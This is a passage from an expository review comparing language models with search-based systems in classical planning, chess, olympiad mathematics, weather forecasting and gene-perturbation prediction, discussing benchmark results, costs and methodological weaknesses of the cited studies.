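The same domain, Spanner, is hard for a planner whose estimates ignore deletions. The estimate treats a used spanner as still usable, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts. The planner therefore has no reason to pick up a second spanner, and the mistake becomes apparent only at the gate, when the worker can't go back. Childsnack causes a similar problem because the estimate ignores that ingredients run out. This explains much of LAMA's trouble, but not every planner does as badly. DecStar, which exploits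 the independence of different parts of a task, solved 38 of the Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved 15.

In Miconic, by contrast, taking one passenger to a floor never makes it impossible to take another, so ignoring deletions does little harm, and all three planners solved every task. A language model could also solve these tasks by fetching the passengers one at a time, but the plans are very long. LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps, and a single wrong floor can invalidate the whole plan. Length is probably the main reason Gemini missed nine of these tasks, though GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

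Output limits may cause some of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro can use up to 65,536 reasoning tokens, and it sometimes reached that limit on scrambled tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan in Blocksworld. At that rate, the limit allows about 1,400 steps, fewer than the longest Miconic plans need. Testing with a higher limit would be an easy way to find out how many failures the current one causes.

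Rovers also has long plans, and the planner has to keep track of up to 29 vehicles with different equipment and routes. Gemini solved only one fewer Rovers task when the names were scrambled, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain its difficulty there. Keeping track of all this seems a more likely cause, though nobody has isolated its effect.

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves later. No simple strategy solves every map, and a program that can try a sequence of pushes and undo it has an advantage, though not a huge one, since Scorpion Maidu still failed on more than half of the tasks.

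Monti and colleagues tried to eliminate the need for search by using straight corridors with one box, where the only thing to do is keep pushing. GPT-5 and two other reasoning models became much less accurate when the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that small counting errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of miscounting at each step, a model would get through 25 steps correctly 78% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%.

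The corridor results don't establish the basic limit on planning ahead that Monti and colleagues infer from them. A long corridor drawn in text characters is mainly a counting test, and GPT-5 produced valid plans of hundreds of steps when every location had its own name in a formal description. Monti and colleagues also left GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and capped its output at 32,768 tokens. Their results do show that a model can fail at Sokoban for reasons unrelated to search.

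### Scrambled names and familiar domains

Random names in planning tasks used to make language models fail, but they do less harm to recent models. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks but none with random names. The number of tasks solved fell by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5, 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that did better on ordinary tasks tended to have smaller drops.

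Older models can still depend heavily on names. Debnath and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks repeatedly, each time replacing more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40% when they had replaced every name. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow, but it never refused to answer.

A model could still score well on scrambled tasks from memory if it recognised the original domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, for example by noticing a grid on which something pushes something else. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its score depended mainly on recognition, scrambling should have hurt far more in these last four domains. But Gemini solved seven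 fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

This is good evidence against simple recall, but a model could still have absorbed a general strategy for lifts or spanners from its training data, even if it could not name the domain. The tasks were new, but the domains were public, and several have been standard for decades. A test on unpublished domains would settle this better than scrambling names.

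### What a plan costs

Planners remain far cheaper to run. At the same assumed prices as for SAT solving ($10 per million tokens and $0.05 per core-hour), Gemini costs about 66 cents on a task that uses its full reasoning allowance, while a planner that runs for its full 30 minutes costs 2.5 cents. On the many tasks that a planner solves within five seconds, Gemini costs thousands of times as much.

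For 66 cents, a planner could run for 13 hours instead of half an hour. The extra time would probably raise the planners' scores, but perhaps not by much, because the number of states grows fast and the search may hit the memory limit first.

### Are there two planning abilities?

Larger models may not be better at every part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Some questions were local, such as which actions are possible now or what state would follow an action. Others were about the whole space of states, such as whether a lorry could ever reach a certain situation or which facts are landmarks.

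They analysed the answers with a method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. The model that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties of the question, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, the chance of a correct answer is 0.27, and perfecting the first would raise it only to 0.30.

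Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning. It covers the local questions, and it improved with model size and with written reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, covers questions about the whole space and hardly improved with either. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%, so the statistical evidence for a sharp division is modest.

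Huang and colleagues found more direct support by giving Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of reachable states, which raised its score on reachability questions from 56.9% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to generate the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly. But supplying the correct list didn't help with landmark questions, which supposedly need the same ability.

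The bigger problem is that none of these models had more than 27 billion parameters. Results from September suggest that larger models don't have the same limit. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. One of its four equally weighted categories is pure enumeration, in which the model must give the exact number of different states a net can reach within a given number of steps.

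OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 96.4% over the four categories at the easy level and 90.9% at the medium level. Even if it was perfect in the other three categories, it must have counted the states correctly in at least 85.6% of the easy cases and 63.6% of the medium ones. Longer reasoning raised its average at the hard level from 31.3% at medium effort to 77.8% at the highest setting. These nets are not planning tasks, and the model could have reached its hard-level average while counting poorly. But a fixed limit on enumeration now looks more like a property of small models than of language models in general.

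At the hard level of the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%, far below the best score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If that difference carries over to planning, Gemini's 245 solved tasks already understate what language models can do.

### Shortest plans, numbers and deadlines

In all 360 tasks, any valid plan counted as a solution, even if a shorter one existed. Corrêa and colleagues judge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, and they know of no purely generative method that guarantees a shortest plan.

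Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig target blocks out of different towers and stack them. It found shortest plans with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at around 25. An A* planner, which unlike LAMA guarantees shortest plans, solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit.

But these puzzles were easy in a way that a general planner doesn't exploit. Each target sat in its own tower, so the length of the shortest plan is simply

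C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, and n is the number of targets. Two targets with seven and three blocks on top take 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. A short script could clear the towers and stack the targets optimally every time, without any search. The time limit was also one thirtieth of what Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, so that parts of the puzzle interfered, Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks. But it solved only 10% optimally, compared with 21% in the original version, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Even the 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision". When Gemini does find a shortest plan, its answer includes no proof that the plan is shortest. Bohnet and colleagues knew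 the optimal length only because they had a formula for it.

There is less evidence about richer kinds of planning. *LexiCon* (2025) adds temporal constraints, which restrict what may happen during a plan as well as how it ends. Reasoning models often found optimal plans when there were few constraints, but with ten, most models failed to find any valid plan for more than half of the problems. The models tested are now more than a year old.

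Numeric planning adds quantities such as fuel or storage space. The International Planning Competition has numeric tracks for optimal plans, good plans and speed, with conditions such as "the fuel left minus the fuel needed is at least zero". Corrêa and colleagues left numeric and temporal planning out of their test. Planners are the established choice for such problems and can offer guarantees that a model's answer lacks, but this is weaker evidence of a lead than a comparison with current models on the same tasks would be.

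### What remains of "language models can't plan"

The claim's prediction about behaviour failed within about two years, but its account of how models plan is harder to judge. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacks everything and rebuilds the towers from the table. To do this, it has to keep track of hundreds of blocks whose positions are new, which takes much more than retrieving a similar plan. A sceptic could still call this recalling an algorithm, since the strategy appears in any textbook that covers the domain, but people also plan by applying familiar methods.

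The sceptics' claim is still strongest for tasks where no familiar method works and a bad move can't be undone. Sokoban is the nearest example among the eight domains, and the planners still lead there by 22 to 15. The 2026 numeric competition keeps its domains and problems secret from entrants until the evaluation. Language models tested on such domains before publication would have no known method to follow, so a win there would refute most of the sceptics' claim.

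## Chess: a network alone against a network with search

A bad move in chess, like a bad push in Sokoban, can prove ruinous many moves later, and in chess an opponent is also trying to exploit it. Language models now solve about as many planning tasks as classical planners do, but they remain far weaker than engines at chess. The transformer design can't be the whole reason, because transformers trained only on chess have reached grandmaster level without search. It is therefore easier in chess than in planning to distinguish a lack of training from a lack of search.

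### How an engine chooses a move

A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Stockfish avoids most of them by alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has found that move A leaves White slightly better against every reply. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it examines wins a knight for Black. B is already worse than A, so Stockfish skips Black's other replies. If it always examined the best moves first, it would reach only about 54,000 of the 729 million final positions.

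Stockfish's small scoring network is fast because moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so Stockfish can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This helps it score millions of positions per second. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

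DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, use Monte Carlo tree search. Their networks are larger and slower, so they examine far fewer positions and have to choose them well. For each position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives every legal move a probability of being best. The search then repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

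where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries.

| Move | Q | P | Tries | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 11 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 |

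The search tries A again. If A's average stays the same, its value drops to 0.74 and B's rises to 0.75, so the search tries B next. It spends most of its tries on promising moves but occasionally returns to neglected ones. When the search finishes, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, using a search guided by its network to choose moves. The search picked better moves than the network would have alone, so training adjusted the network to predict those moves. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

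Stockfish's fast search currently beats Leela's more selective one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a long-running list of chess engines in April 2026. With that lead, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela, counting a draw as half a win.

### What a network can absorb from search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to train a network to evaluate chess moves as Stockfish does, but without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, the transformer scores each legal move once and picks the move with the highest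 score.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. It was still weaker than Stockfish, whose evaluations it was trained on. Against other programs on the site, the transformer reached 2299, while Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that programs play on, and that programs may exploit the network's tactical mistakes more effectively. Ratings earned against people and against programs may also not be comparable.

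They also ran a tournament among several engines, some with their search switched off.

| System | Network picks a move directly | Network scores each legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | | | 2711 |

Stockfish is rated 412 Elo points above the network trained on its output, so its expected score against that network is about 91%. Just 400 steps of search per move raised Leela's rating 440 points above its better result without search, and AlphaZero's 478 points above its own.

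The transformer had still learned a lot. It found the complete winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer Leela network that, without searching, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

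A network may even be better than a search at recognizing some kinds of positions, such as a fortress, which the weaker side can hold because the opponent can't break in. A search can go many moves deep and still show only that one side has more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a position in which its network finds the only move that holds the draw.

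Two of the faults that Ruoss and colleagues found came from their set-up. The network received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. They had also labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning. Mate in three therefore had the same label as mate in five, and the network sometimes failed to finish a won game. As a workaround, they let Stockfish choose the move in overwhelmingly won positions, so the "searchless" player had some help from search.

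A fuller game history and better labels could fix those faults. The limit on calculation is harder to fix. The network does the same amount of work on every move it scores, whereas a search can run longer when a position is complicated. Increasing the network's size from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 tournament points, but doubling it from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would close the gap to Stockfish.

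### How much training replaces how much search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect.

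On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times as much training also needed about 15 times less computation during the game to play equally well. If the network stayed the same size, a player that examines 225 positions per move would need to examine only 15 after ten times as much training. After a hundred times as much, it would need to examine only one, so it could play without looking ahead.

The extra training saves money only if the network plays enough moves. Suppose training costs $1,000 and search costs one cent per move. Training ten times as much costs another $9,000 and saves about 0.93 cents per move, so it pays for itself after roughly 960,000 moves. A popular website would reach that number quickly, but for a researcher analysing one game, more search is cheaper.

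Jones warns that such smooth scaling may be specific to Hex. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength also rose predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but more slowly than in Jones's data. In chess, it may rise more slowly still. Ruoss and colleagues' first increase in network size, about 15-fold, added 234 points, whereas Jones's rate would have added nearly 600. The comparison is loose, because their networks learned by copying a teacher, while Jones's learned from their own games.

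### How language models play in 2026

A language model's chess rating depends heavily on the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1149 on the ChessBench leaderboard, according to a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July (*ChessBench*, 2026). (This leaderboard is unrelated to Ruoss and colleagues' dataset of the same name.) *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a preview version at 1869 on another leaderboard. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates it at 2201 on a scale tied to Lichess. These tests use different opponents and scales, so the figures can't show whether the model improved.

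A model that rarely makes illegal moves can still play weak ones. ChessBench measures legality by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 scores 0.764. But GPT-5.4 ranks only fourth in playing strength, 120 points behind Gemini.

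Some moves counted as illegal aren't chess errors. On ChessBench, giving a Claude Opus model a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, so working out which moves were legal had evidently been a major difficulty. But more than a quarter of its moves were still illegal when it only had to copy one from the list, which suggests trouble with instructions or notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also counts badly written answers as illegal. These badly written answers made up 14.4% of the answers from a Claude Opus model but only 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning.

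Puzzles show weak moves more clearly. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, no frontier model had found more than 40% of these moves. Five human players tried about 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75% right, and the others got between 40% and 50%. With so few puzzles per player, a score of 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the human scores are only a rough baseline.

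Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark in October 2026, partly because some Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before giving a move. The new version prompts the model for an immediate answer when its token budget runs out. Failing to answer is a weakness in a game with a clock, but it doesn't show that the model would have chosen a bad move.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested newer models on 1,000 positions from human games. They call a move a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a mistake in 89% of the positions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 87%. If mistakes were independent, a player who avoided them in 89% of positions would play 40 moves without one in only about 1% of games.

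The results in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) already look dated. The paper tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players, and some lost to a program that moved at random. The 2025 version of the paper shows that OpenAI's o3 was among the models that never beat Maia-1100. In later games run by Bhaskar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated above Maia-2200, which imitates much stronger players.

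Kaggle's Game Arena has language models play each other by text, without tools. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported in February that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the arena's chess ranking, well ahead of Google's previous generation of models. This shows progress among language models, but games between them can't measure how far they are behind a chess engine.

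Bhaskar and colleagues measured that distance. On their scale, Stockfish is rated 2085 when it examines 100 positions per move and 2597 when it examines 1,000. Gemini is rated 2201, so it plays about as well as Stockfish limited to a couple of hundred positions per move. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071, and a single game with it often costs more than $15.

### A language model with a chess network inside

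Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a model that plays chess and explains its moves. It joins a small general language model, SmolLM3-3B, to a Leela network with 240 million parameters. The Leela network processes the position, and extra layers pass its internal representation to the language model as the language model generates text.

Queen learned in three stages:

1. The connecting layers trained on questions with answers that a program could check, such as which pieces stand on a file or which captures are possible after several moves.
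2. The combined model trained on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which Bhaskar and colleagues had filtered with Stockfish to remove bad and illegal moves.
3. In each of seven rounds, the model suggested three moves and analysed the positions they led to. Another language model merged the analyses into one explanation, Stockfish helped to filter out bad ones, and Queen trained on the rest.

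The third stage resembles AlphaZero's training because Queen learns to give in one answer what it previously found by looking ahead. This stage raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on the same scale. Queen doesn't search when it plays, but both Leela and Stockfish contributed to its strength.

The Leela network's contribution is easy to overstate. Bhaskar and colleagues report a rating of 514 without it, measured after the second stage, so the fair comparison is with the full model's rating of 1782 at that point. The 514 also appears to be the rating for losing all 32 games, so it doesn't show how much weaker the model was. A version with the Leela network but without the first stage also got 514, which means the language model had to learn to read the network before it could benefit from it.

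The Leela network on its own still plays better than Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to how hard it is to express the network's knowledge in language. Queen's explanations are also weaker than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol rated their use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations.

### Too little chess, or a limit of general learners?

Much of the evidence points to a lack of chess training. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an early OpenAI language model, the full list of moves in standard notation. It solved 66.5% of their puzzles, while AlphaZero's network without search solved 56.1%. They left out GPT-4, a more capable model in general, because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish games without illegal moves. Chess skill evidently doesn't rise in step with general ability, and it probably depends on how many games a model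 has seen and in what form. Liu and colleagues found that extra chess training brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to much larger reasoning models.

General models can also improve quickly at games. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that within months, frontier models went from barely beating this card game to winning more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting, but they won at most 20% of the time at the hardest.

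Queen lost every game without its chess network, which is the best evidence for a limit. But its language model is far smaller than frontier models, and the test came before the seven rounds that added most of the full model's later strength. Running those rounds on a larger language model that reads the board as text would be a much better test.

Chess so far gives little reason to doubt that a general network could learn to play like a grandmaster, but broad training hasn't been enough to teach one to do so. There is more reason to doubt that a network could match the best engines without search, because even Leela's networks, which learned only chess, gained hundreds of rating points from a short search.

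## Hybrid systems and simple baselines in mathematics and science

In 2024, two hybrid systems from Google DeepMind together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. This was AI's first medal-level result there, and it was helped by the combination of network and search that AlphaZero had used in chess. General language models overtook the two systems a year later. In weather forecasting, networks with no built-in physics now have the best average scores, although researchers dispute how well they predict record heat. In biology, large networks trained on data from millions of cells performed worse in 2025 than a formula that adds two measured effects.

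### How AlphaGeometry proved theorems

AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combined a language model with a symbolic deduction engine. The engine applies geometric rules, such as "if the sides of two triangles match, so do their angles", to the known facts. It adds the conclusions to those facts and repeats until it reaches the statement to prove or finds nothing new.

The task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equally long, the angles at B and C are equal. An engine that only compares separate triangles cannot prove this, because there is just one. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD. Their sides match in pairs (AB = AC, BD = CD, and AD belongs to both), so the angles at B and C are equal.

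Proofs of olympiad problems often need several extra points, and the rules don't determine which ones. AlphaGeometry's language model suggested a point, the engine deduced what it could from the new diagram, and they repeated this until the proof was complete or time ran out. The model learned from synthetic problems. A program drew random diagrams, let the engine deduce facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. Points that appeared in the proof but not in the problem statement became examples of useful additions.

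AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems adapted from past olympiads. On the same problems, gold medallists averaged 25.9 and silver medallists 22.9, according to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024). That paper also reached the silver level without a language model by combining a deduction engine with Wu's method, which turns geometry into polynomial equations. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), an even simpler baseline that added points at random also solved 25 problems, and a heuristic for choosing the points solved 28. AlphaGeometry's success therefore seems to have come more from testing many added points with an exact engine than from the language model's choice of points.

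An engine can also produce incorrect proofs if its code has bugs. The heuristic's developers had an IMO gold medallist check its proofs by hand because some of AlphaGeometry's proofs had contained errors, possibly from faults in its implementation.

The engine's formal language was another limit. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the original system could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 and solved 54% of all the problems. Its successor could express 88% and solved 84%. Among the problems each system could express, the share solved rose from about 82% to 95%. If that share had stayed at 82%, the richer language alone would have raised the total solved to about 72%, which is more than half of the improvement.

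### How AlphaProof searched

AlphaProof worked on algebra and number theory. It wrote proofs in Lean, whose checker accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, and it treated proving as a single-player game. A position was the list of statements still to prove, a move was a line of Lean, and the program won when the list was empty. Like AlphaZero, it used a network to guide a tree search.

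Unlike a move in chess, a move in a proof can split the problem into parts. To prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, the program might treat even and odd n separately. It then has to prove both cases, so the value of the move depends on the harder one.

AlphaProof practised on a large collection of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Each proof that the checker accepted became training data, and the improved network could then prove harder statements. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variants of the problems and trained on those.

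AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but under easier conditions than the students had. The systems took two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while students have four and a half hours per session. People also had to translate the problems into a formal language first, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*.

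### General models take the lead

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced the first gold-medal scores by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Reuters reported in *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025). Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems, according to GDN Online. The evidence for Google's result was stronger. The IMO certified it, whereas OpenAI had not entered the contest, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI relied on grades from three former medallists.

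The hybrid's lead over general models had lasted about a year. But proofs written without the formal language could no longer be checked automatically, and Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, mentions concerns about how to verify them. The lack of automatic checking matters little at a contest, because expert graders read every answer, and the IMO's president said the graders found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. It matters more for a long research proof that few people can judge.

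Proof checkers are still used for this reason. By October 2026, general models could solve problems well beyond school level, but the proof behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm still came with a Lean version.

### Three ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over a short time. It repeats this until it reaches the day it has to forecast. In simplified form, each step is

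x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · [D(x) + P(x)]

where x is the state of the atmosphere and D is the rate of change that follows from the laws of physics. P is a set of approximate formulas for clouds and other processes too small for the boxes. The best-known such model is the IFS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

A purely learned model, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, uses neither D nor P. It learns from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six. A forecast takes minutes on one graphics processor. However, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that most learned models still get their starting state from a physics-based system.

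Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that keeps D and replaces P with a neural network. Its developers wrote D so that training can pass errors back through it, which lets the network learn to reduce errors in the forecast, including those that build up over several steps. The comparisons below rarely include NeuralGCM because its published forecasts use boxes about 170 km wide at the equator and don't include the temperature near the ground.

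Learned weather models now lead on most average scores. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on weather from 2022. HRES was slightly better one day ahead. At longer range, Microsoft's Aurora gave the most accurate temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast.

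### The dispute over record heat

A network trained on data with no 41 °C day in London might be unable to predict one, whereas the laws of physics apply at any temperature. Zhongwei Zhang and others seemed to confirm this worry in a 2025 preprint, where they found that the physics-based model HRES beat learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A 2026 study by Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, shows how much that result depends on the scoring.

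The earlier study looked only at forecasts for times and places where a record occurred, so it ignored false alarms. A model that predicted record heat every day would do well on that test. Biegert and colleagues counted both missed records and false alarms. Their rates imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Kind | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
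|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | physics-based | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | learned | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | learned | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | learned | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES catches the most records but also raises by far the most false alarms. The learned models predict fewer records because they were trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C, that average is 37.8 °C. If the old record is 40 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C, the forecast misses the new record even though the model may have estimated the odds correctly.

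No single score can determine which behaviour is better. One score that Biegert and colleagues tried can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss, and it favours the learned models at longer range. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave might still prefer HRES. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects each model's systematic errors before scoring it. GraphCast beat HRES on every type of record, but the correction uses the actual outcomes, so the result measures how much useful information a forecast contains, not how well it would have served anyone at the time.

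Forecasts that give probabilities avoid the problem with averages. Wessel and colleagues tested two such learned systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the IFS ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. They used the Brier score, which averages

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. They also included a simple statistical correction of the ensemble, called EMOS, which adjusts its average and spread separately for each place.

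| System | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ensemble | | 39–45% |
| IFS ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned systems did best on the Brier score, but EMOS, a formula with only a few adjustable parameters per location, removed more than half of the IFS's disadvantage. EMOS did as well as the networks on complete misses. Comparing the networks only with the uncorrected ensemble would have exaggerated how much they add.

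Even the list of records is uncertain. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the time. When they used ERA5, an older reconstruction, only 40% of the same heat records appeared, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the learned systems, by 7% to 19%. The station results make the finding for heat fairly convincing, although it covers only 2022 and the resolution of the IFS ensemble has since increased.

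The result is also weaker evidence about extrapolation than it seems. A record in these tests is any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for a given place, month and hour. A record July temperature for London may already appear in the training data for Seville, and a network can apply what it learns from one place to another. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can predict tropical cyclones or rainfall more extreme than anything in the historical data.

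### Simple formulas for gene perturbation

Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to make one gene in a cell more or less active, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. Testing every gene in every cell type would cost too much, so researchers have trained large networks on data from millions of cells to try to predict the results.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such pretrained networks and two other deep-learning models. One test used 100 genes that an earlier experiment had activated singly and 124 pairs that it had activated together. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The baseline was

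ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

where y is a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale. If a gene measures 5 in untreated cells, 7 with A activated and 4 with B activated, the prediction for both is 7 + 4 − 5 = 6. The formula uses no data on pairs and can't represent any interaction between A and B. Every network had a substantially larger error.

None of the networks was better at finding the interactions themselves than a baseline that predicted no change from untreated cells. Several gave almost the same prediction whichever genes had been activated.

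A second test asked for the effects of genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. The baselines were the average response to the other genes and a linear model,

Ŷ = G W Pᵀ + b

G contains ten numbers for each measured gene, P contains ten for each perturbed gene, and b is the average response. W contains the 100 weights that connect G and P. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline. The best method was the same linear model with P taken from perturbation experiments on another type of cell. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only slightly.

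Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to review their code, which makes it less likely that they ran the models incorrectly. But their four datasets all came from cancer cells. *Systema* used ten datasets and also found that simple averages did about as well as established deep-learning methods.

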